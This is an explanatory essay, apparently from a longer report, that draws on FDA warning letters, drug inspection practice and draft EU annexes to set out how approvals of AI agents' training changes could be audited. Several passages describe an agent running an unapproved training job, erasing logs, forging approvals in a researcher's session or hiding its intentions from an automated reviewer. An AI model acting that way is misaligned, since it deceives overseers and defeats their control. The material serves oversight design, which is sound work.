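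A second record doesn't help if someone has erased it. The FDA's *Fareva Amboise MARCS-CMS 723502* (2026), a warning letter to a French factory making sterile medicines, describes cleanroom air particle counters whose dates and alarm limits operators could change without restriction. The counters' memory held several failing counts, but the batch records contained only the passing retests. The inspectors could compare the two only for recent data, because an outside contractor had deleted everything older while calibrating the counters, and the factory had no backup.

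Fareva Amboise promised retraining and bought new counters that would send their data to a server. The FDA objected that retraining was the only immediate remedy for what looked like "data suppression", and that the company had not committed to assessing batches it had already released. The European Commission's draft Annex 11 would add a more practical safeguard by requiring companies to keep backups at a safe distance from the original data and off its network, and to test that they can restore them. An AI company would also have to make sure that no agent could delete both the original and the backup.

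### Three verdicts on a claim

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if no entry is missing. Signatures and hash chains protect integrity, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this difference into a method for checking statements such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim must specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. Drafts of AI logging standards mostly leave the third of these open. The audit then ends in one of three verdicts:

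- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each action followed the policy.
- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one such action broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must itself be complete.
- Undecidable: anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

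Under these rules, a single failing trial injection contradicts a claim that Ava reported every result. The letter does not contain enough evidence to decide whether Ava tested its products on the spectrometer between 23 and 30 September.

Zhao's example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a particular policy. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a "grant", a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, before the email goes out. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

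| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable | Settings do not show which emails the agent sent |
| One email has a grant from 10:02:11 and a delivery at 10:02:15, and all three records agree | That email complied | The claim for March still needs every other email to match |
| The user confirmed another email in the agent's chat window, but a complete server log has no grant for it | Contradicted | A confirmation in the agent's own interface is not a grant |
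| A third email has no grant on record, but the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for that email | The grant may have existed |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth | A person may have used the account |

The chat confirmation is the closest match to the training-change example, where the company's approval system stored a click under the researcher's name. Zhao would not treat the confirmation as approval, even if the user had meant to send the email, because the policy required a grant from a separate server. The firm should have kept that server's log, but the auditor can't conclude from its loss that nobody approved the email.

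### Why a company's own log can never be enough

Zhao also proves that some evidence can never support a claim. The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out but never invents them. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as the mail gateway, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. If such a writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the proof assumes the account's owner gave it. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

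Applied to training runs, the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose the only evidence is the company's log, which lists three runs, each with an approval. The claim is that a person approved every run.
2. In one possible history, the company made exactly those three runs, so the claim is true.
3. In another, it made a fourth run without approval and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.
4. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both.
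5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule can return only "undecidable".

However many runs there were, a company's own log can't show that it is complete, because it could look the same if an unapproved run had been left out. Signing the entries doesn't help, because the signatures would also be the same. An outside party that holds a copy of the latest hash can show only that nobody changed the entries the hash covers. In a test that Zhao cites, a hash chain over a log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 injected faults, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

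The same reasoning applies to approvals. Even if an outsider, such as a cloud provider, recorded every run, its list couldn't support the claim that a person approved the runs if the approvals existed only in the company's database. The same records could exist even if nobody had approved them.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. A single run covered by the claim is enough if a complete, independent approval log contains no approval for it, even if other records are missing.

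The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, since staff at a drug laboratory might well invent a test. But dropping it would only add possible histories, so the proof that a company's own log is insufficient would still hold. The assumption about signed-in accounts matters more, because an agent working in the researcher's session could produce an approval that the server records perfectly but the researcher never gave. Zhao's "supported" therefore depends on the identity controls working, and it does not show whether the approver understood the request.

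Zhao proves only a necessary condition for support. Independent records are not enough without a point that every action must pass through, such as a gateway that carries all the firm's email. Zhao also has not tested the method on real records. A test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### The fourth run

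In the training-change example, suppose the company claims that a named researcher approved every training run its agents proposed that week. Its approval log lists three runs, including the one at 10:00, and every signature and hash verifies. The inspector then asks for the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to the chips in a computing cluster. They show four runs. The one missing from the approval log started at 02:10 under an agent's service account and used 64 chips for five hours.

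The job may have an innocent explanation. It could have been a test of a finished model, which the claim does not cover, or a restart after an approved run crashed, or an engineer could have used the agent's account. If the scheduler stored the hash of the configuration file, the inspector could check whether it matched an approved one. A match would not fully settle whether the job was approved, because the specimen approval allowed "one run", and the company should have decided beforehand whether a restart counts as another.

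If the job turns out to be a run that the claim covers, and a complete approval log outside the company's control has no approval for it, the claim is contradicted. If the company keeps the only approval log, it could say that the log had lost an entry. The claim could then be neither confirmed nor contradicted, but a regulator that put the burden of proof on the company could still refuse to accept the run.

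Whether the scheduler's log counts as an independent record depends on who is under audit. Zhao treats other teams in the same firm as independent writers, because only the agent and the team that runs it are being audited. That works for a company checking its own agents, as long as the agents have no administrator rights over the cluster. An outside regulator audits the whole company, so for the regulator the scheduler's log is another company record. The table lists four records that an AI laboratory would probably have and who would normally control each one.

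| Record | What it could reveal | Who controls it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Each job's account, start, end and number of chips | The company's infrastructure team, or a cloud provider that runs the cluster | Jobs that someone starts directly on a machine |
| Storage log | Which data a job read, and when it saved a new version of a model | The company's storage team, or a cloud provider | What the files contained |
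| Billing records | Chip-hours used | The cloud provider, if the company rents its chips | Runs on chips the company owns or has already paid for at a flat rate |
| Power readings | How much electricity the machines drew, and when | The data-centre operator for each room, the electricity supplier for the whole site | Small runs, and the difference between training a model and running one |

Billing is a useful check when the company pays for chips by the hour. Suppose the three approved runs used 1,400 chip-hours and the provider charged for 1,720. The extra 320 would match a fourth run using 64 chips for five hours. To hide that run, an agent would have needed to change the provider's bill as well as erase the run from the scheduler.

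Power readings would be much less sensitive. If each chip and its cooling drew one kilowatt, the fourth run would have added 64 kilowatts. At a site drawing 20 megawatts, that is about 0.3%, which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide. Power readings are better suited to detecting very large runs, particularly where a company owns its chips and so gets no bill from a provider.

Zhao recommends naming a second record-keeper for every important kind of action and routinely comparing the two records. The second record should contain only the fields needed for the check, with limits on who can see it and for how long. For training runs, an account number, start and end times, a chip count and a configuration hash might be enough, and none of these would disclose the company's methods. A company that owns its whole data centre would have to let an outsider keep the second record, and it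 may resist doing so.

These records wouldn't show that a refusal had been deleted, because a run that never started uses no chips. Consecutive numbering would help. If change requests 4471 and 4473 are on file, the inspector can ask for 4472, much as a missing page stands out in a bound laboratory notebook. But deleting the latest request would leave no gap, so the inspector could miss it unless someone outside had already received its number.

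Counting runs would also miss a change made during an approved run. If the agent replaced some of the training data, the approval log and the scheduler would still show the same number of runs. The storage log might show that the job read a file not on the approved list, but the inspector would notice only by comparing the files as well as the totals.

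## Whether the signer reviewed what was signed

A signature can be genuine, on time and tied to the right file even if the signer never opened the file. Suppose the researcher in the training-change example signs the specimen approval record at 09:40 with a fingerprint key, an outside service timestamps it within a minute, and every hash matches. The approval system also logs that the researcher first opened the request at 09:39:48, twelve seconds before signing. The signed statement begins "I have read the evaluation report", but twelve seconds is not long enough to read it.

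Part 11 would accept an electronic signature as complete even if the signer hadn't reviewed the record. It requires companies to display what a signature means, but doesn't require anyone to show that the stated meaning is true. Most of the drug rules relevant to the quality of a review are in Part 211, and they regulate the reviewer more than the review itself.

### An independent quality unit

The quality unit's independence comes from its "responsibility and authority" to approve or reject materials, procedures and products under section 211.22 of the eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. The section does not use the word "independent". The unit may also check that any errors in the production records have been fully investigated.

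The section also requires the company to give the unit access to adequate laboratory facilities. A reviewer who can have a sample tested does not have to accept the production department's figures. An AI company could similarly give its review team enough computing power to repeat an agent's trial run before approving a change.

A separate team is more likely to read a request critically than a researcher whose project is waiting for approval. But the team's members still work for the company, and managers can let the separation lapse, as happened at Ava when quality control staff gave approvals reserved for quality assurance. An independent reviewer can also sign without reading the request.

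### Second reviewers, training and accountability

A second reviewer helps only if the two people check separately. If each misses one faulty change in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss about one in 25. If the second person trusts the first and signs without checking, the two together still miss one in five, and the record looks the same. In the specimen, the outside reviewer signed at 09:36 and the researcher at 09:40, so the researcher may have relied on the first signature. The approval system could hide each decision until both people have entered theirs. Even then, they could make the same mistake if both read only the agent's summary.

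21 CFR 211.25 requires staff to have the education, training and experience for their jobs, and qualified people must keep their GMP training up to date. Section 11.10(i) of Part 11 has a similar requirement for people who develop, maintain or use electronic record systems. Training records can show that a signer was probably able to understand a document, but not that the signer read it. They would also go out of date faster at an AI company, where a course from January may not cover a training method that an agent proposes in June.

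Paragraph (j), the source of Part 11's accountability policies, is meant to deter falsification. It is a weak deterrent against careless approval, because carelessness usually has no consequences. If one change in 200 is harmful, someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time. The specimen's wording helps a little, because a researcher who signs "I have read the evaluation report" instead of "approved" without reading it has made a false statement and not just been careless.

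### The Dabur letter

The quality unit at a factory in Silvassa, India, signed records that did not match the underlying data. *Dabur India Limited* (2026), an FDA warning letter of 24 July to a maker of over-the-counter medicines, describes errors in batch records and in certificates of analysis, which report a batch's test results. For several batches, the reported acidity, viscosity or melting range differed from the figure in the laboratory's data books.

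None of the errors involved a failing result, so careless copying is more likely than an attempt to pass bad batches. Anyone who had compared the two documents could have found the errors. For other batches, Dabur could not produce the test procedures, workbooks or data sheets behind the certificates, so a reviewer who asked for the original data would have had nothing to check the certificates against.

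The list of observations that the FDA (2026) gave the factory after the January inspection describes a more obvious warning that the quality unit missed. The laboratory had gone five years without a failing microbiology result, and the quality unit had never questioned why. All the finished-product microbiology results that the investigator reviewed recorded zero colonies. But when the investigator watched staff read the test plates on 12 January, several plates had colonies, and two had too many to count. One person counted the colonies, and nobody checked the counts.

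Dabur also gave the investigator a falsified equipment logbook, a more deliberate offence. Management had said that one production line made only one type of product. After several days' delay, the company produced a logbook that supported this, but the investigator then found the original in the document room, and it listed several other products. The FDA also counted the false logbook among the quality unit's failures. But careful review would mainly have caught the mismatched test results, and it could not have stopped someone from writing a new logbook for the inspection.

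Dabur blamed the mismatches on its transcription practices and on a quality unit without the resources for proper review. The FDA objected that the company was treating the mismatches as "isolated procedural gaps". It told Dabur to assess whether the unit had enough authority and resources, and to provide for a complete final review of each batch before the unit decides whether to release it.

### The Purolea letter

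Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic medicines in Livonia, Michigan, let AI write the documents that its quality unit should have reviewed. The FDA inspected the company in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. The letter was the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its GMP duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). Earlier letters about AI dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

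Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. The FDA objected that the company had not checked whether these documents were accurate and complied with GMP, which violated the quality unit's duty to approve or reject procedures and specifications. It did not object to AI drafting them. The quality unit had also failed to make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

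The investigators then found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, the studies that show a manufacturing process works reliably. The company replied that it had not known about this legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Reading the agent's output more carefully would not have solved that problem, because a reviewer could have confirmed every sentence in the procedures and still not noticed that a whole step was missing. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought the company's basic difficulty was that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong".

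The same could happen with the training change. The agent's evaluation report might give accurate coding and safety scores but leave out a test of whether the new examples teach the model to hide its mistakes. To notice the gap, the researcher would need a list of required tests compiled by someone other than the agent.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, the FDA requires that any AI output be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. Neither a second AI agent nor an employee from another department would meet this condition. But the FDA did not specify what the reviewer must read or what record the review must leave. DLA Piper advises companies to give staff clear instructions on how, when and where to document their reviews.

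The letter is limited evidence of how the FDA would treat a superficial review, because Purolea also had insects and leaves in its factory and released products without testing them for microbes. The agency has not yet said in a similar letter how it would treat a competent company whose quality unit approved each AI-generated document in twelve seconds.

### Human review in the draft Annex 22

European regulators have gone further in describing what a human reviewer of AI output should do. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft released for comment with the new Annex 11, covers AI models in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning or have probabilistic outputs, and generative AI, including large language models, "should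 not be used in critical GMP applications". For less critical work, a company may use generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

The agent in the training-change example is a generative model, so it would be ineligible for critical work in a drug factory. An AI laboratory could hardly adopt that exclusion, because its business is building and using such models. The draft's clauses on human review are easier to transfer.

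Those clauses apply when a model informs a person's decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision. The company should include the person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It should monitor that person's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk and on how well the company has tested the model, the person may have to check every output.

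In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) takes this to mean that the less a company knows about its model, the more it needs to know about its reviewers. Few companies seem ready for that. Under the draft, a model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes. In the experience of the Pharmaceutical Online columnist, a consultant, teams are much more used to testing software than to proving that a human reviewer is reliable.

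The final version may drop the draft's exclusion of generative AI. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page on its workshop of 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports support for allowing such models. EMA asked experts at the workshop what human oversight is still necessary once a company has technical guardrails, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of guardrails and oversight.

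The EMA inspectors' work plan sets the same deadline for Annex 22 and the new Annex 11, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. Until then, the human-review clauses are proposals that inspectors cannot enforce.

### Seven minutes for each change

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so agents can propose changes much faster than people can read them. If the company's agents submit 400 changes a day that need approval, and six people each spend eight hours reviewing them, the reviewers have 6 × 8 × 60 = 2,880 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes for each change.

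That is an upper limit, because it leaves no time for lunch or for asking the agent a question. An approver who needs ten seconds to understand a line of code could read 43 lines in that time. At five seconds each, the 2,600 training examples in the researcher's request would take more than three and a half hours. If every change needs two signatures, the average falls to 3.6 minutes.

The company would need 25 approvers to give each change half an hour. It could instead sort the changes by risk. If 380 of the 400 were simple enough to review in two minutes, the other 20 could have 106 minutes each. This depends on sorting the changes correctly, and the researcher's request would still get only about half the time needed to read every example.

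An inspector can do this calculation without trusting the company's logs of who read what. If those logs showed an average of 20 minutes for each of the 400 changes, the six approvers would each have worked more than 22 hours that day, and the inspector would know the logs were wrong. An AI law could also include section 211.25's requirement for "an adequate number of qualified personnel". By explaining that its quality unit lacked resources, Dabur in effect admitted that it fell short of such a standard.

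People who receive too many approval requests also find ways to avoid them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that some users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approve commands without fully understanding them, because of fatigue or a lack of expertise. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had let the agent run any command beginning with "python" without asking. That setting removed most of the protection that approval provides, because a Python program can do almost anything the user's computer allows.

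### Whether software can give the approval

OpenAI already lets a separate AI agent approve or refuse Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where Codex can work freely. Could a decision like that count as human approval of a training change?

The best argument that an automated reviewer's decision could count as a person's approval is that a person wrote the reviewer's policy and switched it on, and so approved in advance whatever the policy allows. But that person has not seen the change, so the approval is like the pre-signed forms at Tentamus. The drug rules let a machine replace one of two people only at listed steps, such as weighing an ingredient, and the quality unit's approvals are not on the list. The Beijing limit requires "explicit human approval", which is hard to reconcile with a decision that no human made.

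An automated reviewer could still refuse changes, because the limit applies only to approvals. This would save people little reading if most requests were acceptable. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, the automated reviewer examined 720 and refused seven. A person who had to approve everything it let through would still have 713 requests to read. Refusals might be more common for training changes, which are a different kind of request.

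The reviewer also makes mistakes. It refused 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

If an AI company uses software like this to screen changes, the approval record should show which decisions the software made. If software and human approvals both appear only as "approved", an inspector cannot count how many changes a person considered.

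### Traces of a review

A record can include signs that a person worked on a document, but it can't show whether the person understood it. Each sign becomes weaker evidence once approvers know that someone is counting it.

| Trace | What it can show | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Documents opened, and for how long | Whether the approver had the evaluation report on the screen before signing | Approvers open every file in a tab and go for coffee |
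| Questions asked | That someone noticed a particular detail, especially if the agent then corrected it | A compulsory comment box fills up with "looks fine", or an agent drafts the questions |
| Rejections | That approvers are willing to refuse a change | Approvers with a quota reject trivial mistakes, or agents submit weak changes for them to reject |
| Reasons in the approver's own words | What the approver thought the change would do | Approvers paste in last week's reasons |

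Access records are often better evidence that a report went unread than that it was read. A report open for 20 minutes may have gone unread, but if the researcher never opened it, a claim to have read it is probably false. But the researcher might have studied a copy the day before, so the system should let approvers record that they read it earlier and attach that copy. An agent working in the researcher's session could also open and scroll through documents, which is another reason to keep agents off the device used for approvals.

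To interpret a 1% rejection rate, an inspector would need to know how many changes the company's approvers should have rejected. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees but still refuses most of the dangerous ones in tests. Dabur, by contrast, recorded no failing microbiology results for five years, which was suspicious because the plates had colonies on them.

One way to check whether signers review what they sign is to plant errors in it. Drapeau proposes testing reviewers on specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The result would hold only for that person using that version of the system for that task. *VITAL*, a framework for AI agents in drug development by Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), similarly treats human review as a control that companies must validate as part of the workflow.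 Such tests are needed because of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier define in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs.

Suppose the AI company hides 20 changes with known faults among the 8,000 that its approvers see in a month, and the approvers reject nine of the 20. They are catching about 45% of such faults, although with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from a quarter to two-thirds. The company would have to stop the planted changes from running even if they were approved, and later mark them as tests in the record. It would also have to vary the planted changes, because approvers may learn to recognise them, and a test made of known faults gives little information about new ones.

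This costs much more than a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the same choice for regulators between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources. For a laboratory with thousands of approvals a month, the cost of 20 planted changes seems modest beside the salaries of six full-time approvers.

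Planted errors measure how well people usually review, so they cannot establish whether someone reviewed a particular request. If the researcher caught 19 of 20 planted faults last month but had the 09:40 request open for twelve seconds, and there is no sign that they read it earlier, the inspector should give more weight to that short viewing time.

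## How inspectors check records and what follows a failure

An inspector who sees that the researcher had the 09:40 request open for only twelve seconds can ask what the evaluation report said. The inspector needs access to the company's staff to ask this and to the original files to check the answer. Drug inspectors have long had access to both, as well as sanctions for companies whose records turn out to be false.

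### The right to enter and open the computers

Section 704(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA investigators enter a factory at reasonable times and inspect it in a reasonable manner, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. At a drug factory they can inspect records as well as equipment, but not pricing data or most research data. An AI law that copied the research exemption could keep inspectors from seeing most training records, because AI companies could call them research. Section 704(a) doesn't expressly require staff to answer questions, although most do.

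Section 11.1(e) of Part 11 extends inspections to computer systems, so an investigator can ask an analyst to open a result and its audit trail in the laboratory software instead of providing a printout. At the AI company, the same power would let an inspector see the live approval system and the list of people and agents with administrator rights.

The FDA can also demand records without visiting. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 22 warning letters that followed such requests in the fiscal year to September 2025, only one of them to a US firm. Remote checks save travel, but the company chooses and copies what it sends. PIC/S's international guide for inspectors, *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (PI 041-1, 2021), limits remote inspections to a company's systems for managing data. Inspectors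 must normally visit the site to verify the data itself.

Since 2012, US law has also treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry. Without this rule, a company with falsified records would do better to refuse entry than to hand them over, because the FDA couldn't prove what they contained. Tentamus, where staff tried to remove bags of torn records, faced this charge in addition to the others. Four other firms that received warning letters in fiscal 2025 had refused entry or restricted access, according to Hartmann and Oestreich. Two were in India, one in China and one in Canada.

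The obstruction rule covers conduct connected with an inspection. A regulator could punish an AI company for deleting its scheduler logs months before anyone planned an inspection only if a separate rule required the company to keep them.

### Following one batch back to its raw data

Inspectors can't read every record, so they often choose a few finished batches and work backwards from them. The same method would suit an AI company, where an inspector could start from a model already in use.

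| Step | In a drug factory | At the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a finished item | A batch that the company has sold | A model that the company has released |
| Read the summary | The certificate with the batch's test results | The list of approved changes to its training |
| Open the original data | The files on the instrument's own computer | The configuration, the data list and the raw output of the evaluation |
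| Look for work outside the file | Other tests from the same day, and blank forms that staff never returned | Jobs in the scheduler with no matching approval, and refused requests |
| Watch the work | An analyst reading test plates | A researcher reviewing a live request |
| Ask about it | The analyst and the supervisor, separately | The researcher and the outside reviewer, separately |

Many of the checks in the PIC/S guide are simple. Inspectors look for pencil marks under the ink and for changes in handwriting between entries by the same person. They check whether forms are within reach of the work, because staff who have to fetch a form will probably fill it in later. On computers, they can compare the time on a report with the time the instrument collected the data, and check whether users can turn off automatic saving.

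The guide also suggests looking for data that varies too little. Real measurements scatter, so identical sets of results may be copies. If every approval at the AI company came exactly 20 minutes after the request, an inspector should suspect that a script produced them.

Inspectors can also look where people have a motive to falsify records. PIC/S mentions raw materials that repeatedly only just pass, and productivity targets that a process cannot meet. It also warns that a company that believes it has "no risk" of data failures has probably not assessed its risks properly. At an AI company, an inspector might start with approvals signed the day before a launch.

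Choosing records by risk matters because random samples easily miss rare falsification. Suppose the AI company has 8,000 approvals from one month and 160 are false. An inspector who can recognise a false approval has about a 64% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 50, and about 95% in a sample of 150. If only five are false, the sample of 150 has about a 9% chance of including at least one.

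### The samples that nobody took

The FDA's *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026), a warning letter of 22 May to a maker of non-prescription medicines in Guadalajara, Mexico, describes a false record that investigators might never have found by searching the files. A microbiologist had documented collecting routine samples. When FDA investigators asked about the samples during a December 2025 visit, the microbiologist admitted that nobody had taken them.

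The microbiologist also admitted routinely counting colonies before the required incubation period ended, and the company confirmed it. Slow-growing microbes may not be visible that early, so the counts could have been too low.

If nobody takes a sample, there is no failing result to delete and no extra test run in the instrument's memory. The right person could still sign the false record on time, and a digital signature on it would verify. A count of used test plates might have exposed the missing samples, but only if someone had kept one and compared it with the records. Jaloma's computer records would have been a poor check in any case, because its gas chromatography instrument had no working audit trail, the dates on its files were wrong, and several files were missing without a backup.

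Jaloma responded by adding spaces for incubation start and end times to its logbooks, training staff and promising internal audits. The new spaces might help an honest but careless microbiologist keep track of time, but they would not stop someone who records nonexistent samples from making up the times too. The FDA objected that the company had not determined which of the laboratory's existing data was valid.

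The case supports using interviews, but it depended on one person choosing to tell the truth. Someone with more to lose might have denied everything. Separate interviews make lying harder because two people have to invent the same details. In the training-change example, an inspector could ask the researcher and the outside reviewer separately which results in the evaluation report had worried them. The inspector could also question the agent, but it may not remember that morning and could still produce a plausible account. Independent logs of its actions would therefore be better evidence.

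### How inspectors grade a failure

PIC/S sorts deficiencies into critical, major and other. A deficiency is critical if it harms patients or creates a significant risk of harm, or if the manufacturer has engaged in fraud, misrepresentation or falsification. When inspectors find bad practices or weak controls but no proof of fraud, they consider the effect on the product and how far the problem has spread. The AI examples below are invented.

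| Grade | PIC/S example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Staff report the result they wanted in place of a failing quality test | Staff backdate an approval to cover a run that nobody approved |
| Major | Staff write data on scraps of paper and copy it later | Researchers approve changes in a chat, and an assistant enters the approvals each Friday |
| Other | A poorly designed system creates an opportunity for errors in one small area | One team's approval page stays logged in over lunch |

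The scheme isn't entirely consistent. Its general definition classes falsification by the manufacturer as critical, but its examples of "other" deficiencies include one person manipulating non-critical data. Inspectors have to judge whether that person's conduct counts as the company's and whether the data was critical. The second judgment is easier for a tablet's strength than for a change to a training run. Until people know more about which training changes cause harm, an AI regulator would do better to treat any deliberately false approval as critical.

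### From Form 483 to prosecution

The American sanctions usually become more severe in the following order, although the FDA can skip steps.

1. **Form 483.** At the end of the inspection, investigators give managers a list of conditions that may violate the law. It isn't a final finding.
2. **The company's reply.** The company normally has 15 working days to answer if it wants the FDA to consider its reply before deciding on a warning letter. The agency then classifies the inspection as needing no action, voluntary action or official action.
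3. **Warning letter.** The FDA publishes the significant violations and explains what was wrong with the reply. The company has another 15 working days to respond.
4. **Import alert.** Border officials may detain a foreign company's products without examining each shipment. Jaloma's alert came on 23 April 2026, a month before its warning letter.
5. **Refused applications.** The FDA may withhold approval of new medicines, or of changes to existing ones, that name the factory.
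6. **Consent decree.** The company and the government agree on terms that a court can enforce. These often stop production until an outside expert certifies the factory and the FDA accepts the result.
7. **Prosecution.** Selling adulterated drugs can be a crime even without intent, and the penalties are heavier if prosecutors prove intent to defraud.

Most inspections don't lead to official action. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers 1,309 inspections in fiscal 2025, including 61 by partner regulators. Inspectors found nothing objectionable in 22% of them, the FDA left the company to correct problems voluntarily in 60%, and official action was warranted in 18%.

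The FDA reviewed nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a factory. By May 2026, it had turned down about 12% of them, at least temporarily, because of a factory's condition. In more than half of those cases, the factory already had an official-action classification, or a provisional one, when the company applied. A drug maker can therefore lose future sales over old records, which gives its managers a commercial reason to fix them.

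The process is slow. The FDA reports that in fiscal 2024, the median time from a Form 483 to a warning letter was 183 days, and to an import alert 159 days. These figures come from only 27 actions, including regulatory meetings, at factories named in pending applications.

The company can often keep selling while it waits. According to Hartmann and Oestreich, the FDA generally has to persuade drug makers to recall products voluntarily. It recommended a recall to Kenil Healthcare, an Indian company, on 26 March 2025. Kenil agreed on 9 April and began the recall on 24 April. An AI company could finish training a model and deploy it in much less than 183 days, so an AI regulator would need the power to pause a training run while it investigates.

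### What a company must do to recover

The FDA wanted much more from Jaloma than new logbooks. It strongly recommended an independent consultant and told the company to provide:

- an investigation of every laboratory, manufacturing operation and system, with a reason for anything left out
- interviews with current and former employees, preferably by an outsider
- a retrospective review of the false or missing data, and an assessment of the risk to patients
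- a statement of whether the people responsible could still influence the company's data
- a commitment to extensive annual audits by a qualified consultant for at least two years after the repairs.

Former employees are useful witnesses because they no longer depend on the company for a salary. The agency also asked whether Jaloma would hire a "Chief Integrity Officer" to receive anonymous complaints. PIC/S makes similar demands and warns that severe punishment may discourage other employees from telling investigators what they know. It advises regulators to respond in proportion to the health risk when a company reports further failures, so that companies keep reporting them.

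These demands are thorough, but the company hires and pays the consultant, who may want more work from it. The review also can't recover the result of a sample that nobody took. If an AI company had kept its files, however, an outsider could repeat the agent's trial run and judge whether the change was safe. That would help decide whether the company could go on using the model, but the original change would still have lacked approval.

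### Able Laboratories, Ranbaxy and repeat offenders

Able Laboratories, a New Jersey maker of generic medicines, had passed earlier FDA inspections. In 2005, investigators compared its paper results with the data on its laboratory computers and found that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones. Able recalled all its products, stopped production and went bankrupt. Four former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2007.

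Dinesh Thakur, a director at Ranbaxy Laboratories, then one of India's largest drug makers, checked data the company had submitted to regulators and found extensive fabrication. He left in 2005 and alerted the FDA. The agency blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy medicines in 2008, and the company accepted a consent decree in 2012. In May 2013, it pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received more than $48 million under a law that rewards people who report fraud against the government.

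Even with an informed witness, the Ranbaxy case took about eight years to reach a guilty plea. That September, the FDA placed another of the company's factories, in Mohali, on import alert, according to Drug Discovery News' *The element of surprise*.

Whistleblowers can report only what they know. Fabricating records at a drug company usually involves people, and one of them may object. If an AI agent wrote a false approval by itself, perhaps no employee would know to report it.

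Jaloma is also a repeat offender. The FDA had sent it a warning letter in March 2012 for not doing required tests on finished products, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER*. In August 2020, the agency put the company on a different import alert after samples of one of its products failed testing. The FDA's 2025 letter to Empower Pharma, an American company that prepares medicines to order, repeated several observations from 2022, Hartmann and Oestreich note.

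These cases show that a warning letter doesn't reliably change a company, but we can't use them to estimate how often letters fail, because the FDA has no reason to send another letter to a company that reforms.

### Announced and surprise visits

A company with notice of an inspection can complete missing forms and coach its staff. The FDA mostly inspects American factories unannounced, but it has generally announced foreign inspections. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also reported that investigators abroad may depend on the inspected company for translation. An interpreter paid by the company could soften an answer like the Jaloma microbiologist's.

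On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced that it would carry out more surprise inspections abroad, building on a pilot programme in India and China, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025). 24x7's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* reports that the agency said it had found serious deficiencies at foreign sites more than twice as often as at domestic ones, even though foreign companies often had weeks to prepare.

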